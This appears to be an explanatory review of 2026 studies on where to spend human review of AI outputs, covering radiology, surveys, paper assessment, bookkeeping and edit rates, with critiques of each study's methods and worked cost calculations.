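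A likely error may still be a poor use of a reviewer's time if they can't fix it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by this score:

chance of being wrong × ease of repair × impact ÷ cost of review

They tested the rule on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, and half of the answers contained planted errors. When 144 answers could be reviewed, ranking by risk alone and ranking by their score each found about 40% of the errors. But the available evidence was enough to repair about 102 of the errors found by their score, compared with 43 of those found by risk alone.

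However, the score left more severe errors unreviewed, because the benchmark treated the most serious kinds as the hardest to repair. None of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of the evidence entered the review queue. The benchmark also gave no credit for withholding a wrong answer that nobody could repair, although a real reviewer could do that. A rule that favours easy repairs could be a bad choice for an organisation that mainly worries about severe errors.

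Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that a reviewer's opinion is worth something only if it could change the decision. Suppose an AI system puts a patient's chance of disease at 10%. A radiologist would say "ill" for a fifth of such patients, which raises the estimate to 40%, and "healthy" for the rest, which lowers it to 2.5%. Here is what asking the radiologist is worth, before paying for their time:

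| Cost of a missed case | Cost of a needless treatment | Treat if the chance exceeds | Decision without the radiologist | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $100 | 17% | Don't treat | $28 |
| $100 | $100 | 50% | Don't treat | $0 |
| $10,000 | $100 | 1% | Treat | $0 |

In the last row, missing a case would do so much harm that the hospital would treat the patient even if the radiologist said "healthy". The radiologist's review wouldn't change the decision, so high stakes alone don't make review valuable.

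Shah and colleagues tested the idea on chest X-rays, with five radiologists and five conditions. Their rule predicts what the radiologist will say and how that would change the AI's estimate, then selects the cases with the largest expected saving. These are the average gains per case when radiologists reviewed 20% of the X-rays, in units of the less costly error:

| Relative cost of errors | Shah and colleagues' rule | Cases closest to the decision threshold | Cases where the reader should add most information | Random cases |
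|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.164 | 0.144 | 0.092 | 0.076 |
| Missed case 5 times as costly | 0.191 | 0.189 | 0.129 | 0.109 |
| False alarm 5 times as costly | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

When false alarms were the more serious error, the radiologists' opinions would almost never have changed the decision, so no rule for choosing cases gained much. In the other two settings, choosing the cases closest to the threshold did nearly as well and is much simpler. The study counted the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth, so it can't detect errors that they shared.

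Other methods use human checks to improve an estimate instead of correcting each output. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, consider a firm that wants the average answer to many survey questions and has AI predictions for all of them. The best number of human answers for each question is proportional to:

√( importance × difficulty ÷ cost per answer )

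Difficulty is the variance in people's answers that remains after using the AI's predictions. The firm doesn't know it in advance, so the method estimates it while collecting answers. The method matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer human answers in simulations, but only up to 4.5% fewer in a real survey with 68 questions. In this setting, another answer to a question is worth only a quarter as much after 20 answers as after 10. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) applies similar reasoning to statistical tests. Its method collects a human label only when the information is worth the cost, and sometimes does so without using the AI first.

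An organisation can also choose which parts of an output to check. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) splits the assessment of 3,408 machine learning papers into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, all scored by AI models. Its rule for choosing which aspects humans should judge favours those that matter for the overall rating and where the AI predicts human judgement poorly. The average error in predicting a paper's rating was about 0.70 points with GPT-5-mini's scores alone and 0.475 when these were combined with human judgements on three aspects. That was about the same as with human judgements on all ten (0.481). These results may be optimistic, because an AI model extracted the human judgements from the same reviews that supplied the ratings.

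The rule never selected ethics, which fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed. A method that learns from past variation tends to overlook rare problems, including the errors the referee was worried about. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always check rarely discussed aspects such as ethics and also review a random sample of papers in full. Adding ethics to the human checks hardly changed prediction accuracy.

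### Reviewers in AI-assisted bookkeeping

The value of the next review also depends on who does it. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) analysed six months of logs from an accounting platform where bookkeepers confirm or correct an AI model's categorisation of transactions. The logs contain 541,621 reviews by 483 bookkeepers, who confirmed 71% of the model's predictions.

Sinha and Pandey claim that a reviewer's value depends mainly on calibration, by which they mean correcting the model when, and only when, it is wrong. They consider calibration a better guide than activity, speed, agreement with colleagues or tenure. They judged each correction by whether it "survived", meaning that no other reviewer later overturned it.

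They first built a score that rewarded quick, consistent reviewing with few changes of mind. Among reviewers who rarely revised their own decisions, it failed to identify the good ones:

| Group | Reviewer–client pairs | Average behaviour score | Corrections that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Expert" | 1,211 | 70.1 | 99.2% |
| "Overconfident" | 577 | 76.2 | 5.2% |

Sinha and Pandey defined the groups by whether at least 85% of corrections survived, so the groups were bound to differ in survival. The informative result is the behaviour score, which was higher for the group with lower survival. Speed and decisiveness therefore look like poor measures of a reviewer's value.

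Tenure made little difference: between 98.5% and 99.4% of corrections survived at every level of experience. But when nearly all corrections survive, the rate can't vary much with experience. These high rates also suggest that the "overconfident" pairs made very few corrections, so the 5.2% may be a poor guide to how they would do if they corrected more.

The claim about calibration is weaker than it looks, because the study uses survival both to identify calibrated reviewers and to measure their value. Survival is a form of agreement with colleagues, and a correction that nobody looks at again survives automatically. Survival also misses AI errors that a reviewer confirmed as correct. In a separate test, Sinha and Pandey estimated how much 120 reviewer–client pairs contributed to a reconstruction of the AI model. The contributions correlated weakly with the number of labels (0.24) and not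 detectably with calibration or survival. Sinha and Pandey attribute this to the system's use of majority vote to combine labels, which hides the effect of any one person. They may be right, but the main claim still lacks independent support.

Their method for choosing transactions is better supported. It uses past data to predict whether a reviewer will confirm the AI's answer, and sends people the 20% of transactions least likely to be confirmed. On clients that the method hadn't seen before, reviewers had corrected 92.5% of the selected transactions. The unselected transactions contained 29.1% of all corrections, compared with 36.3% when the AI model's own confidence determined the selection. Even a perfect ranking would have missed about 23% of corrections, because reviewers had corrected more than 20% of all transactions.

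### Edit rates

Organisations often have records of how many outputs reviewers changed, but that share can be a misleading measure of the value of review. In the literature project on urban heat, for example, Claude extracted information from 577 papers after screening, and the researchers endorsed, modified or rejected each section of the results. Of 959 sign-off decisions, 627 (65%) were "modify" or "reject".

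Li and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that human review had a substantial impact. The AI was not necessarily wrong 65% of the time, however, because the team changed its criteria along the way. At first, Claude only had to identify papers that discussed certain feedback effects. Later, a paper also had to report a number for the effect, or enough information to calculate one. A reviewer could therefore reject an extraction that correctly followed the original instructions. The count also treats a small clarification the same as the removal of a false result.

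Edit rates can also understate the value of review. One reviewer noticed that Claude was recording temperature effects of urbanisation in general, not specifically those of the heat that people release. The team added criteria to the instructions, and Claude applied them in later extractions, so most of the benefit came from outputs the reviewer never had to edit.

An edit rate can show that some review processes aren't worth their cost, because a reviewer can't fix more outputs than they change. If a check costs $3 and an error costs $50, reviewers must change at least 6% of outputs for review to break even, assuming every change fixes an error. If they change only 2%, the errors they fix would have to cost at least $150 each on average.
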